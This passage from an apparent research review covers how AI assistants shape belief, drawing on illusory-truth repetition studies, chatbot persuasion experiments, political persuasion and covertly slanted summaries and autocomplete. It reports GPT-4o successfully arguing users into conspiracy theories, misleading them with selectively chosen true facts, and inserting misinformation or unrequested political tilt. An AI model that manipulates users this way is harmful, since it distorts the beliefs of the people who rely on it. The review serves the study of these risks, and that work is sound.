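A single showing produced about half of the total increase in both experiments. A logarithmic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the samples were small and more than 40% of the people who finished the first session are missing from the final results.

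Repeating a claim more often can also work against it if people notice the repetition. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment with a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system said up to seven times that microcredit reduced poverty. The repetition made the claim more believable, but it also lowered belief by making readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them and trust the founder less. An assistant that kept returning to the same political point might arouse similar suspicion.

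In daily life, repetitions come days apart and compete with everything else a person reads. Fazio, Pillai and Patel imitated this in *The Effects of Repetition on Belief in Naturalistic Settings* (2022) by sending trivia statements to the phones of 435 Americans over 15 days. Each statement arrived 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times before participants rated its accuracy. Repeating a statement more often led to higher ratings, so the effect also occurs when repetitions are spread over days. The study still used trivia and people who had signed up to take part.

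The effect can last at least a month. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and found it at every interval. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect averaged 0.46 SD with no delay and 0.25 SD after more than a week, but differences in study design may account for some of that gap.

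### Whether implausible claims benefit

Psychologists long assumed that repetition would make only ambiguous statements seem truer, because people would judge other statements by what they already know. That would protect people well against fringe claims, which many reject on sight. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested the assumption with absurd statements and false political headlines.

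On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), 409 participants rated absurd statements, such as "The earth is a perfect square", 1.11 on average when they were new and 1.13 when they were repeated, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average rating for false but plausible trivia rose from 3.39 to 3.77 with repetition.

The headlines were real examples of fabricated news from around the 2016 election, formatted as Facebook posts. Participants first said whether they would share each one, then answered a few questions about themselves, and then rated the accuracy of old and new headlines from 1 to 4. Repetition raised the average rating of false headlines from 1.65 to 1.77. The increase was somewhat smaller for headlines that clashed with a participant's politics. For one false story mocking a Black Lives Matter protester, a single exposure raised the share who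 rated it as accurate from 11.7% to 17.9% among Clinton supporters and from 18.5% to 35.5% among Trump supporters.

Pennycook and colleagues emphasize that the number of people who rated the false headlines as accurate on average nearly doubled, from 38 to 73. Out of 949 participants, that is a rise of 3.7 percentage points, from 4.0% to 7.7%. This rise is in the same range as the 2 points we invented for the effect of one supportive chatbot answer, but the participants rated the headlines minutes after first seeing them.

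Another possible explanation for the null result for absurd statements is that repetition adds the same amount of belief to every statement, but the measurement hides the increase at the extremes. If people have to answer "true" or "false", a small increase in belief changes their answer only when they are already undecided. The visible effect should then be largest for statements that about half of people believe, and close to zero for absurd or obvious ones. When 503 people judged 80 statements ranging from absurd to obvious, their answers followed this pattern.

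*Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) tested whether repetition makes even highly implausible statements seem more true. The study showed 232 participants such statements five times instead of once, and used a finer rating scale, from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). Repeated statements averaged −41.21 and new ones −43.57, so repetition raised ratings by about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Only 53% of participants rated repeated statements higher, while 28% rated them lower and the rest showed no difference, though some of this variation would arise by chance.

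A hypothetical participant who matches the averages would first rate "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" at −43.6 and, after five showings, at −41.2, which is still 41 points short of the midpoint. If every further five showings added another 2.4 points, the participant would need about 87 more showings to become undecided, and the curve from Hassan and Barber suggests that later showings would add less. But if the same person initially rated another claim at −1, a 2.4-point shift would carry them past the midpoint, and a true-or-false survey would count them as a new believer.

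If repetition works this way, it mainly converts people who were already close to believing a claim. Almost no one is close to believing that the earth is square, but many people may be close to believing the replacement theory, since a third of Americans in the PRRI survey agreed with a loosely worded version of it. Repetition may therefore win more believers for fringe political claims than the word "fringe" suggests.

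Studies suggest that repetition has a small effect on belief in conspiracy theories. In one experiment, repetition raised belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, suspected that this was because the conspiracy theories were less plausible to begin with. They matched 36 conspiracy theories with 36 false trivia statements that people found equally believable, and 296 participants rated the statements from 1 to 6. One exposure raised ratings of the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and ratings of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95.

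Bowes and Fazio conclude that the effect is similar for both, because the difference was not statistically significant in their main analysis. But their experiment had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so the effect on conspiracy theories might be about half as large. Either way, a rise of 0.08 on a six-point scale leaves the average participant on the disbelieving side. People who generally believe in conspiracies gave higher ratings throughout, but repetition did not raise their ratings more than other people's.

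Other experiments show that repetition has this effect even on people who were not already sympathetic to the claim. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it among people who accept the science that the claims contradict. But higher accuracy ratings do not necessarily change what people plan to do. In a COVID-19 experiment reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, false anti-vaccine headlines received an average accuracy rating of 2.56 after several exposures, compared with 2.18 after one. Participants' intentions to get vaccinated did not change accordingly.

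Familiarity can also count against a claim. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that repetition made people more likely to judge a statement true, but also more likely to think it had circulated as fake news. People may interpret familiarity differently depending on where they think they met the claim, for example in a conversation with an assistant or on social media.

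### What weakens the effect

The most dependable way to reduce the effect of repetition in these studies is to have people judge a statement's accuracy when they first see it. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the later effect was 0.10 SD when people had done this, compared with 0.42 SD when they had done an unrelated task and 0.47 SD when they had simply read or listened. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* extends the finding to news headlines. Judging accuracy probably helps because it makes people draw on what they know.

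This protection seems to wear off after about two days. That would explain why Hasher and colleagues found the effect even though their participants judged the truth of every statement from the first session onward. Their sessions were two weeks apart.

General warnings did much less. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that told participants some statements might be false and studies that did not, whether the warning came before the reading or before the test. Such a warning leaves people to work out which statements are false. The notice under many chatbots that the system can make mistakes has the same weakness.

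Information that a particular statement is false works better. On average, it reversed the effect to −0.18 SD, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Ye and colleagues also compared types of information in an exploratory analysis:

| What participants learned about a false statement | Reduction in the effect, in SD | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "disputed" | none detected | 5 |
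| A hedge, such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.57 | 7 |
| A sign that the source was unreliable | 0.73 | 16 |
| A correction right after the statement | 0.91 | 2 |
| A correction at the end of the reading phase | 1.12 | 7 |

The ranking is tentative because it rests on few results, and some experiments conflict with it. Hassan and Barber cite one in which repetition raised belief in a statement even though it first appeared with a qualifier that cast doubt on it. Pennycook and colleagues describe another in which participants learned that all the male speakers, or all the female ones, were lying, but still rated that group's statements as truer than new ones.

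### Whether a rebuttal makes a claim stronger

A writer usually has to repeat a claim to rebut it. Some researchers have worried that readers will forget the correction and remember only that they have encountered the claim before, which would make them more inclined to believe it. Psychologists call this the familiarity backfire effect.

Pennycook and colleagues showed half of their participants false headlines with a tag that Facebook then used, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tag lowered belief by about as much as one exposure raised it, so people believed a tagged headline roughly as much as if they had never seen it. For headlines that suited a participant's politics, belief ratings averaged 1.81 if the headlines had appeared earlier with the tag, and 1.78 if they were new to people who had seen no tags. For uncongenial headlines, both averages were 1.60. The tag did very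 little good, but it did not make matters worse, and Pennycook and colleagues cite other research in which corrections slightly reduced belief.

The meta-analysis found more encouraging results for full corrections, which reduced the effect by more than twice its usual size. A chatbot's explanation of why a theory is wrong is closer to a correction than to a tag, so on this evidence it should leave users less inclined to believe the theory than if they had never asked. The main risk is that users will forget the explanation. Ye and colleagues note that labels about a source's reliability may help only if people recall them when they judge the statement, and the same could be true of a rebuttal read a month earlier.

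### From lists of statements to chatbot answers

Participants in these experiments read trivia lists, headlines and text messages that researchers chose. Ye and colleagues compared studies on more than a dozen features, from reading time to the type of rating scale, but not on whether the statements came from a chatbot. Applying the results to AI assistants therefore requires some inference.

Bouleimen and colleagues had four language models play social media users, showed them one statement in five successive news feeds, and then asked them to rate it alongside new ones. Google's Gemma rated the repeated statement as truer, Alibaba's Qwen rated it higher on every measure, including interest and importance, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did not rate it as truer. These results help researchers decide whether models can stand in for people in simulations, but they do not show how a person responds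 to a model's answer.

Assistants rarely use the same sentence twice, but that probably offers little protection. Paraphrased statements produced an average effect of 0.63 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for exact repetition, but only 16 results concerned paraphrases and the difference was not significant. Under the referential theory, the effect depends on the meaning staying the same. A user who reads that the CIA killed Kennedy, and later that there is no concrete evidence for it, has seen the same names twice, but in contradictory claims.

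The kind of hedge matters too, because readers can infer from "it is unlikely that" that a claim is probably false, but from "some commentators see it as" only that somebody holds the view. The answer in the student's case used the second kind, so it resembles the experiments in which participants received no information about truth, where the average effect was 0.43 SD.

Whether the user asked about the claim may matter most. Someone who types "Is the replacement theory true?" is already judging accuracy, which should reduce the effect of reading the claim for a day or two. Most mainstream chatbots will also rebut it. The student who wanted a number for a slide had no reason to evaluate the rest of the answer. In the laboratory, people who read statements while doing something else, or without any particular task, showed the full effect. Repetition should therefore have the most influence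 when people come across a claim casually and the answer gives no sign that it is false.

The illusory truth effect appears only when a person meets a claim again, which limits what a single answer can do. If the student had never heard of the replacement theory, the answer would have been the first exposure, and its effect would appear the next time the student encountered the theory. Users who ask why the CIA killed Kennedy have usually met the idea many times already, so one more mention adds little to how true it seems.

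A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people an assistant for practical tasks and randomly add a fringe claim to some answers, with a rebuttal, a neutral attribution or no comment. A week later, participants would rate how true they found that claim and others they had not seen. They could also be asked how many people they think believe the claim and whether they would mention it to a colleague, since truth ratings cover only one of the three kinds of normalization.

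## Survey experiments in which the chatbot is told to persuade

Repetition can make a claim more believable without adding any evidence for it. A chatbot can also give reasons and fit them to what the user has just typed. Researchers measure the effect of such arguments in survey experiments, where they instruct a model to change people's minds about a set topic. Conspiracy beliefs shift much further in these experiments than they do with repetition, and the chatbot can either strengthen or weaken them.

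### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Much of this work follows a design that Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence that convinced them. A language model condensed the description into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, which challenged the theory for some of them. With a control group, it discussed something unrelated, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Everyone then rated their statement again.

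Because participants gave their reasons first, the model could respond to them directly. Someone who distrusts the official account of Kennedy's death because of one bullet's path would read about that bullet, which a general article might never mention. Belief fell by about 20% on average. Many psychologists had expected a much smaller drop, because they thought conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence.

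Later experiments tested the same design on narratives closer to the political fringe. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory, and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief in it. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed each person's claim lowered their confidence in it more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Explaining what was wrong with a claim also worked better than labeling it false in the repetition experiments.

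### Which part of the conversation does the work

The model in these experiments is polite, fluent, apparently neutral and full of facts, and any of those qualities could explain the result. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 believers, whose initial confidence in their theories averaged about 82 out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
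|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, with no aim of persuading | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, the model still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Its opening message usually asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of September 11. The model made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

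The experiment was too small to reliably detect differences of less than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so neutrality or politeness might still contribute to the effect.

A second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 believers, tested whether a conversation was needed to lower belief. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8, while a chat about an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the full conversation, 17% after the single message and 1.5% after the unrelated chat.

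The single message is closer to everyday use, where a person may ask one question and leave. Suppose a third of users believe a theory and one good rebuttal moves 15% of those believers across the midpoint of the belief scale. The share of believers would fall by 5 percentage points, more than double the 2 points assumed in the first section's invented example. But the participants had just written out their reasons for believing, and the model was instructed to answer those reasons, whereas a question typed out of curiosity gives an assistant much less to respond to.

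When Costello and colleagues pooled this experiment with the two from 2024, participants moved about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Those with fairly low trust still moved by nearly 11 points. An experiment in which people thought they were talking to a human expert produced similar reductions. People seem to respond mainly to the arguments and defer to the AI only a little.

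### Talking people into one

If chatbots persuade people mainly through evidence, they should be less effective at arguing for a false theory than against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Another model screened the descriptions and asked people who expressed firm belief or disbelief to try again. Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the analysis included only those who answered between 25 and 75. Half of them, chosen at random, talked with a version of GPT-4o instructed to argue for the theory, and the other half talked with a version instructed to argue against it. Participants could send up to ten messages.

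| Experiment | Participants | Change when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with most safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The results with and without safeguards did not differ significantly, because the standard model argued for a theory just as readily when told to. OpenAI's training may stop a model from making such arguments unprompted, but in this test it did not stop the model from making them when an operator asked. The Grok episodes of 2025 also began with changes to instructions.

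Participants chose their own theories, so the results cover many topics. The model raised belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories by 20.5 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued against them. For theories about Kennedy's assassination, belief moved about 14 points in each direction. For theories about manipulated American elections, belief rose by 13.6 points but fell by only 5.6. Only 56 people chose the election theories, and the fall could easily be due to chance, but the gap could be worrying because these were the most partisan claims.

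The average shifts were nearly equal, but they were distributed differently. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% in the group where the model promoted the theory. Small and moderate shifts were more common in the promotion group. Costello and colleagues infer that promotion convinced many people that the theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon their belief more fully. A theory that someone used to doubt but now thinks might have merit has become more normal to them, even if they would not say they believe it.

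Part of the difference may come from the scale. People in the debunking group started at 55 on average. If the other group started at about the same level, as expected with random assignment, participants had slightly more room to fall than to rise. For example, someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by more than 35.

Participants also preferred the model that misled them. Before they learned of the deception, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking model, and the novelty of its information 6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1. They found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but rose more in the group that had heard the case for a conspiracy. One reason may be that people had picked theories they already found partly credible, which the debunking model had to contradict. A company that judged its product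 by user ratings might not notice that it was misleading people.

Hearing a good case for one conspiracy theory apparently also makes others seem somewhat more plausible. Participants answered a 15-item questionnaire about other conspiracies before and after the chat, and their scores rose after a conversation in favor of their chosen theory and fell after one against it.

### Telling the model to be accurate

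In the third experiment, the model's instructions also required it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked as well as before, but promotion produced a rise of 4.8 points instead of 11.9.

The first reason is that the model did not really promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often opened with the case in favor, then presented accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The second reason is that in the rest, the model argued for the theory less effectively than before. The averages imply that belief still rose by about 8 points in those conversations.

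The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 95,705 of the chatbots' claims on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, the average was 77 when GPT-4o promoted a theory and 89 when it debunked one. Under the accuracy instruction, the two averages were 90 and 91.

A model can therefore mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. An answer could include the true claims that some governments have seeded clouds to produce rain and that air samples contain aluminum, but leave out that aluminum is one of the most common elements in the earth's crust. Each sentence would pass a fact-check, but the answer as a whole would support the chemtrails theory. Even in the first two experiments, most of what the promoting model said was accurate, and its most accurate conversations raised belief by 13.4 and 9.7 points.

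An auditor who checks an answer claim by claim will find the false claims but may miss a misleading selection of true ones. For instance, the student's list of views about immigration contains no false statements, because some commentators do see immigration as a deliberate replacement.

### What the conspiracy experiments leave open

After the final ratings, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned that the model might have misled them. They then had a second conversation in which a model rebutted its false claims. Their belief ended 5.8 points lower than before the experiment in the first study and 3.2 points lower in the second. New conspiracy beliefs are evidently not hard to reverse if the correction comes within minutes and addresses the same claims.

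Leaving participants misinformed would have been unethical, but correcting them immediately made it impossible to measure how long their new beliefs would have lasted. The reductions in the 2024 study were much the same two months later. Neither experiment can show whether belief in a false theory would last as long or fade as people encounter contrary evidence. In ordinary use, a misled person may never receive a correction, or may receive one weeks later that addresses a different version of the claim.

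The estimates also cover only people who were undecided. By design, the analysis left out anyone who firmly rejected or accepted the theory they described, and for many fringe theories, most of the population firmly rejects the claim. Laboratory work on repetition gives a reason to care about undecided people, since a small push can move them past the midpoint. But their average rise of 13.7 points cannot be assumed to apply to everyone who uses an assistant.

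The 2026 study also had no group that talked about something neutral. Random assignment supports the comparison between the two sides, which differed by nearly 26 points in the first experiment. Attributing about half of that difference to each side assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell only 1.4 points after unrelated chats, which suggests that the assumption is roughly right, although those participants were believers.

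The largest difference from casual exposure is that the researchers arranged the conversation, which an ordinary user might never start.

### Policy opinions and votes

Conspiracy theories are an unusual test because the evidence usually favors one side, whereas a model can find respectable arguments for either side of most political questions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest set of experiments on such questions in *Science* in December 2025. *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary by the London School of Economics, describes three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and more than 700 issues, from climate change to mortgage rates.

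Arguments packed with facts and evidence persuaded people most, which is consistent with *Just the Facts*. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. If an ordinary model moved opinion by 8 points, a 51% gain would bring that to about 12. Certain prompts raised persuasiveness by 27%. Making models bigger or giving them personal information about the user added little.

The evidence on personal information is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this result with earlier work in which AI-written appeals matched to a person's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones. The studies used different kinds of message, and a profile may add less in a long conversation, which already adapts to what the person says.

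Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The more information the arguments contained, the less accurate they tended to be. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research, 15% to 40% of the models' factual claims were probably misinformation, depending on the model. False claims persuaded people as well as true ones did.

That may seem to conflict with the third conspiracy experiment, where requiring accuracy made the model less effective at promoting a theory. The difference probably comes from how much evidence is available. A model arguing for higher public-sector pay can replace a false figure with a true one and lose little persuasiveness, but few true facts support the claim that officials secretly spray chemicals from airliners. If so, an accuracy rule would protect people better against claims with poor evidence than against fringe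 positions that rest mainly on values.

In a Nature paper, also published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. One test concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that the chatbots were less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. When the team contacted participants again weeks later, about a third of the original shift remained. The commentary adds that in all three countries the models were more likely to produce misinformation when they argued for candidates or positions on the right.

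The size of such effects varies widely with the topic and the scale, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that earlier experiments had reported attitude shifts of 10 percentage points or more. Its own experiments also found sizable effects on political behavior. That matters for normalization because acting on a view in public goes further than rating it higher in a private survey.

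In four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people held typed conversations with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, even the experts. One advantage is that it can draw on information about almost any topic that comes up, and Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence.

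Some effects lasted better than others. The fall in conspiracy beliefs had barely changed two months after the conversations. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a little over half of the effect remained five weeks after a chat about immigration. A third of the effect remained weeks after the election conversations. One possible explanation is that a believer who learns why a theory's main evidence fails has little reason to return to it, while a voter keeps hearing from the other side.

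### The pooled estimate and its units

The AI Trials Observatory is a continuously updated review of randomized trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released its first report in November 2026. Velez and colleagues cite its average effect for conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs, which is 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The evidence for this reduction no longer depends on one experiment, although several of the trials described above share researchers and a design.

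This average comes from conversations that corrected false beliefs, so it does not measure the harm a misleading chatbot does. A separate review of AI-generated misinformation drew on 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarizes that review and notes that more recent studies find that people rate AI-written text as more accurate and credible. The review concerns how people judge misinformation, not how their opinions change after a conversation.

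Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) can also be misleading when studies recruit different kinds of people. The first experiment on promoting conspiracies moved people by 13.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved people almost as far, by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In SD, however, the conspiracy effect was more than three times as large, at 1.18 compared with 0.36.

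The standardized effects differ because the studies had different standard deviations. The conspiracy study kept only people whose opinions started between 25 and 75, which limited the standard deviation to about 12 points. The basic-income study included strong supporters and strong opponents, so its standard deviation was nearly three times as large. A shift of 12 points is therefore about 1 SD in the first study but a third of an SD in the second, so it is safer to compare points on the original scale here.

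### What makes people harder to persuade

People are less open to a chatbot's arguments when they think it is politically biased. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by DiGiuseppe and Robison on perceived bias in language models to support the idea that users who detect an agenda may be harder to influence. This resistance does not depend on whether the chatbot is right, so a user who has heard that assistants lean left could discount an accurate rebuttal of the replacement theory as readily as a slanted argument for a tax.

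A short warning can have a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate people. All participants then talked with a model that argued for a particular position, usually against their own view. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

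Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this gave them no detectable extra protection. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning does not seem to have worked by making people suspicious of the technology in general.

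The reduction in points was modest, about 2 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3 in the second, where it was only borderline statistically significant. The experiments used topics on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

*Just the Facts* offers a partial comparison. Participants who knew in advance that the model would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory moved by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Knowing this seems to have reduced persuasion much less than Orchinik and Rand's literacy warning did, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a reduction of nearly half. Participants in *Just the Facts* also learned only that the model had a goal, while the literacy warning added that it might present one side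 of the evidence, which gave people something specific to look for.

General warnings also did little in the repetition experiments, where people had no conversation in which to apply them. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a research summary reproduced by beSpacific, reports that warning people before or after the writing task did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. People writing an essay may have less attention to spare for the slant of a suggestion than people arguing with a chatbot about housing.

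Knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade does not stop it from changing people's opinions. Participants who had the open conversation about basic income rated the chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than those who chatted about autumn did, but they still changed their opinions. In the literacy experiments, about half of the shift remained even though participants had read a warning just before they began. An everyday user would need to remember such a warning at the right moment, and an operator who wanted to steer opinion covertly would have no reason to display one.

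## Experiments with answers that were not meant to persuade

Most people use an assistant to get a fact, a summary or help with writing, not to debate a topic someone else has chosen. Several experiments recreate such tasks, some using the model's default output and others adding a slant without telling participants. Because the participants are trying to get something done, these experiments are closer to casual exposure than a conversation set up to change someone's mind.

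A model's ordinary answers can have a latent slant, a political tilt that no user or operator asked for. Such an answer may contain no errors, because the tilt can come from which details the model includes and how it describes them.

### Summaries of two historical events

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a tilt affects readers. They recruited 1,912 people, roughly matched to the American population, to read short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 student campaign, led by the Third World Liberation Front, for courses on the histories and cultures of students of color.

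Participants read either Wikipedia's summary or one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they also gave it a set of political opinions taken from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each one, participants answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

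| Version | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant. The shift was small, equivalent to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports that Karell, one of the researchers, called the difference slight.

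The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by about 0.2 points each. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservative summaries may have conflicted with the model's own tendencies and produced weaker texts. Readers may also have resisted opposing views, but that doesn't explain why conservatives moved left after reading liberal summaries.

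The default summaries had no significant effect within any of the three ideological groups. This can happen even when the overall effect is real, because a difference of 0.1 points is hard to detect in smaller groups. But a further analysis found moderate evidence that the default summaries had no effect in these groups, which is difficult to reconcile with the overall result. The evidence for an effect of the default summaries is therefore weaker than the evidence for an effect of liberal framing.

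The experiment compares two texts, and Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares 1,394 pairs of articles, describes two earlier studies of Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings, but Grokipedia was consistently a little to the right of Wikipedia. Someone who learned about the Seattle strike from Grokipedia might therefore be nudged the other way, although these comparisons looked only at the articles and did not test their effect on readers.

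GPT-4o also tended to produce liberal framings of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. Other models may differ. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a Washington Post test in which Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Even Gab's Arya frequently gave left-leaning answers, although nine in ten of its answers in the ISD audit were high-risk. A chatbot's slant on ordinary political questions evidently does not reliably predict how it will handle extremist ones.

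### Search summaries and unfamiliar policies

Search engines now place AI summaries among their results, so many people read AI-written text without opening an assistant. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, gave 2,004 participants mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, some had one that emphasized harms, and the control pages had none. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

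Participants who saw a summary had attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD) closer to its position than people who saw no summary. This effect is nearly twice that of the default history summaries and about the same as that of the liberal ones. Summaries about harms also shifted what people intended to do by 0.21 SD and their support for policies by 0.23 SD. For summaries about benefits, these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, though the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

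Placing the summary at the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support. One explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to rely too much on the first information they receive. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI.

Familiarity mattered for a political topic too. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received search information that favored or opposed the system. Its slant strongly affected their attitudes, but less so if they had come across ranked-choice voting before.

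In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a chatbot before forming opinions on unfamiliar topics in one experiment and allocating funds in another. The chatbot was a version of ChatGPT with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no modification. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* reports that members of both parties leaned toward the bias of the chatbot they had used, compared with those who used the unmodified version. Party loyalty protected them less than it seemed to protect liberals reading conservative history, perhaps because people have few settled opinions to defend on an unfamiliar topic.

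Extremist-adjacent claims can also be unfamiliar, and a user who has never heard of the replacement theory has no rebuttal ready when it appears in an answer. But unlike most unfamiliar policies, such as ranked-choice voting, a claim about a plot to replace white Americans will often conflict with the user's values.

### Suggestions that appear while a person writes

An assistant may have more influence when it helps people put their own views into words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave people a GPT-3-based writing assistant that favored one side of a question about social media. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their texts and in a survey afterward.

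Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues developed this design in two later experiments, published in Science Advances in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favor testing. They could accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key. Another group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

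On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. That is almost five times the shift from the default history summaries and about equal to the shift from the openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so the arguments do not fully explain the shift.

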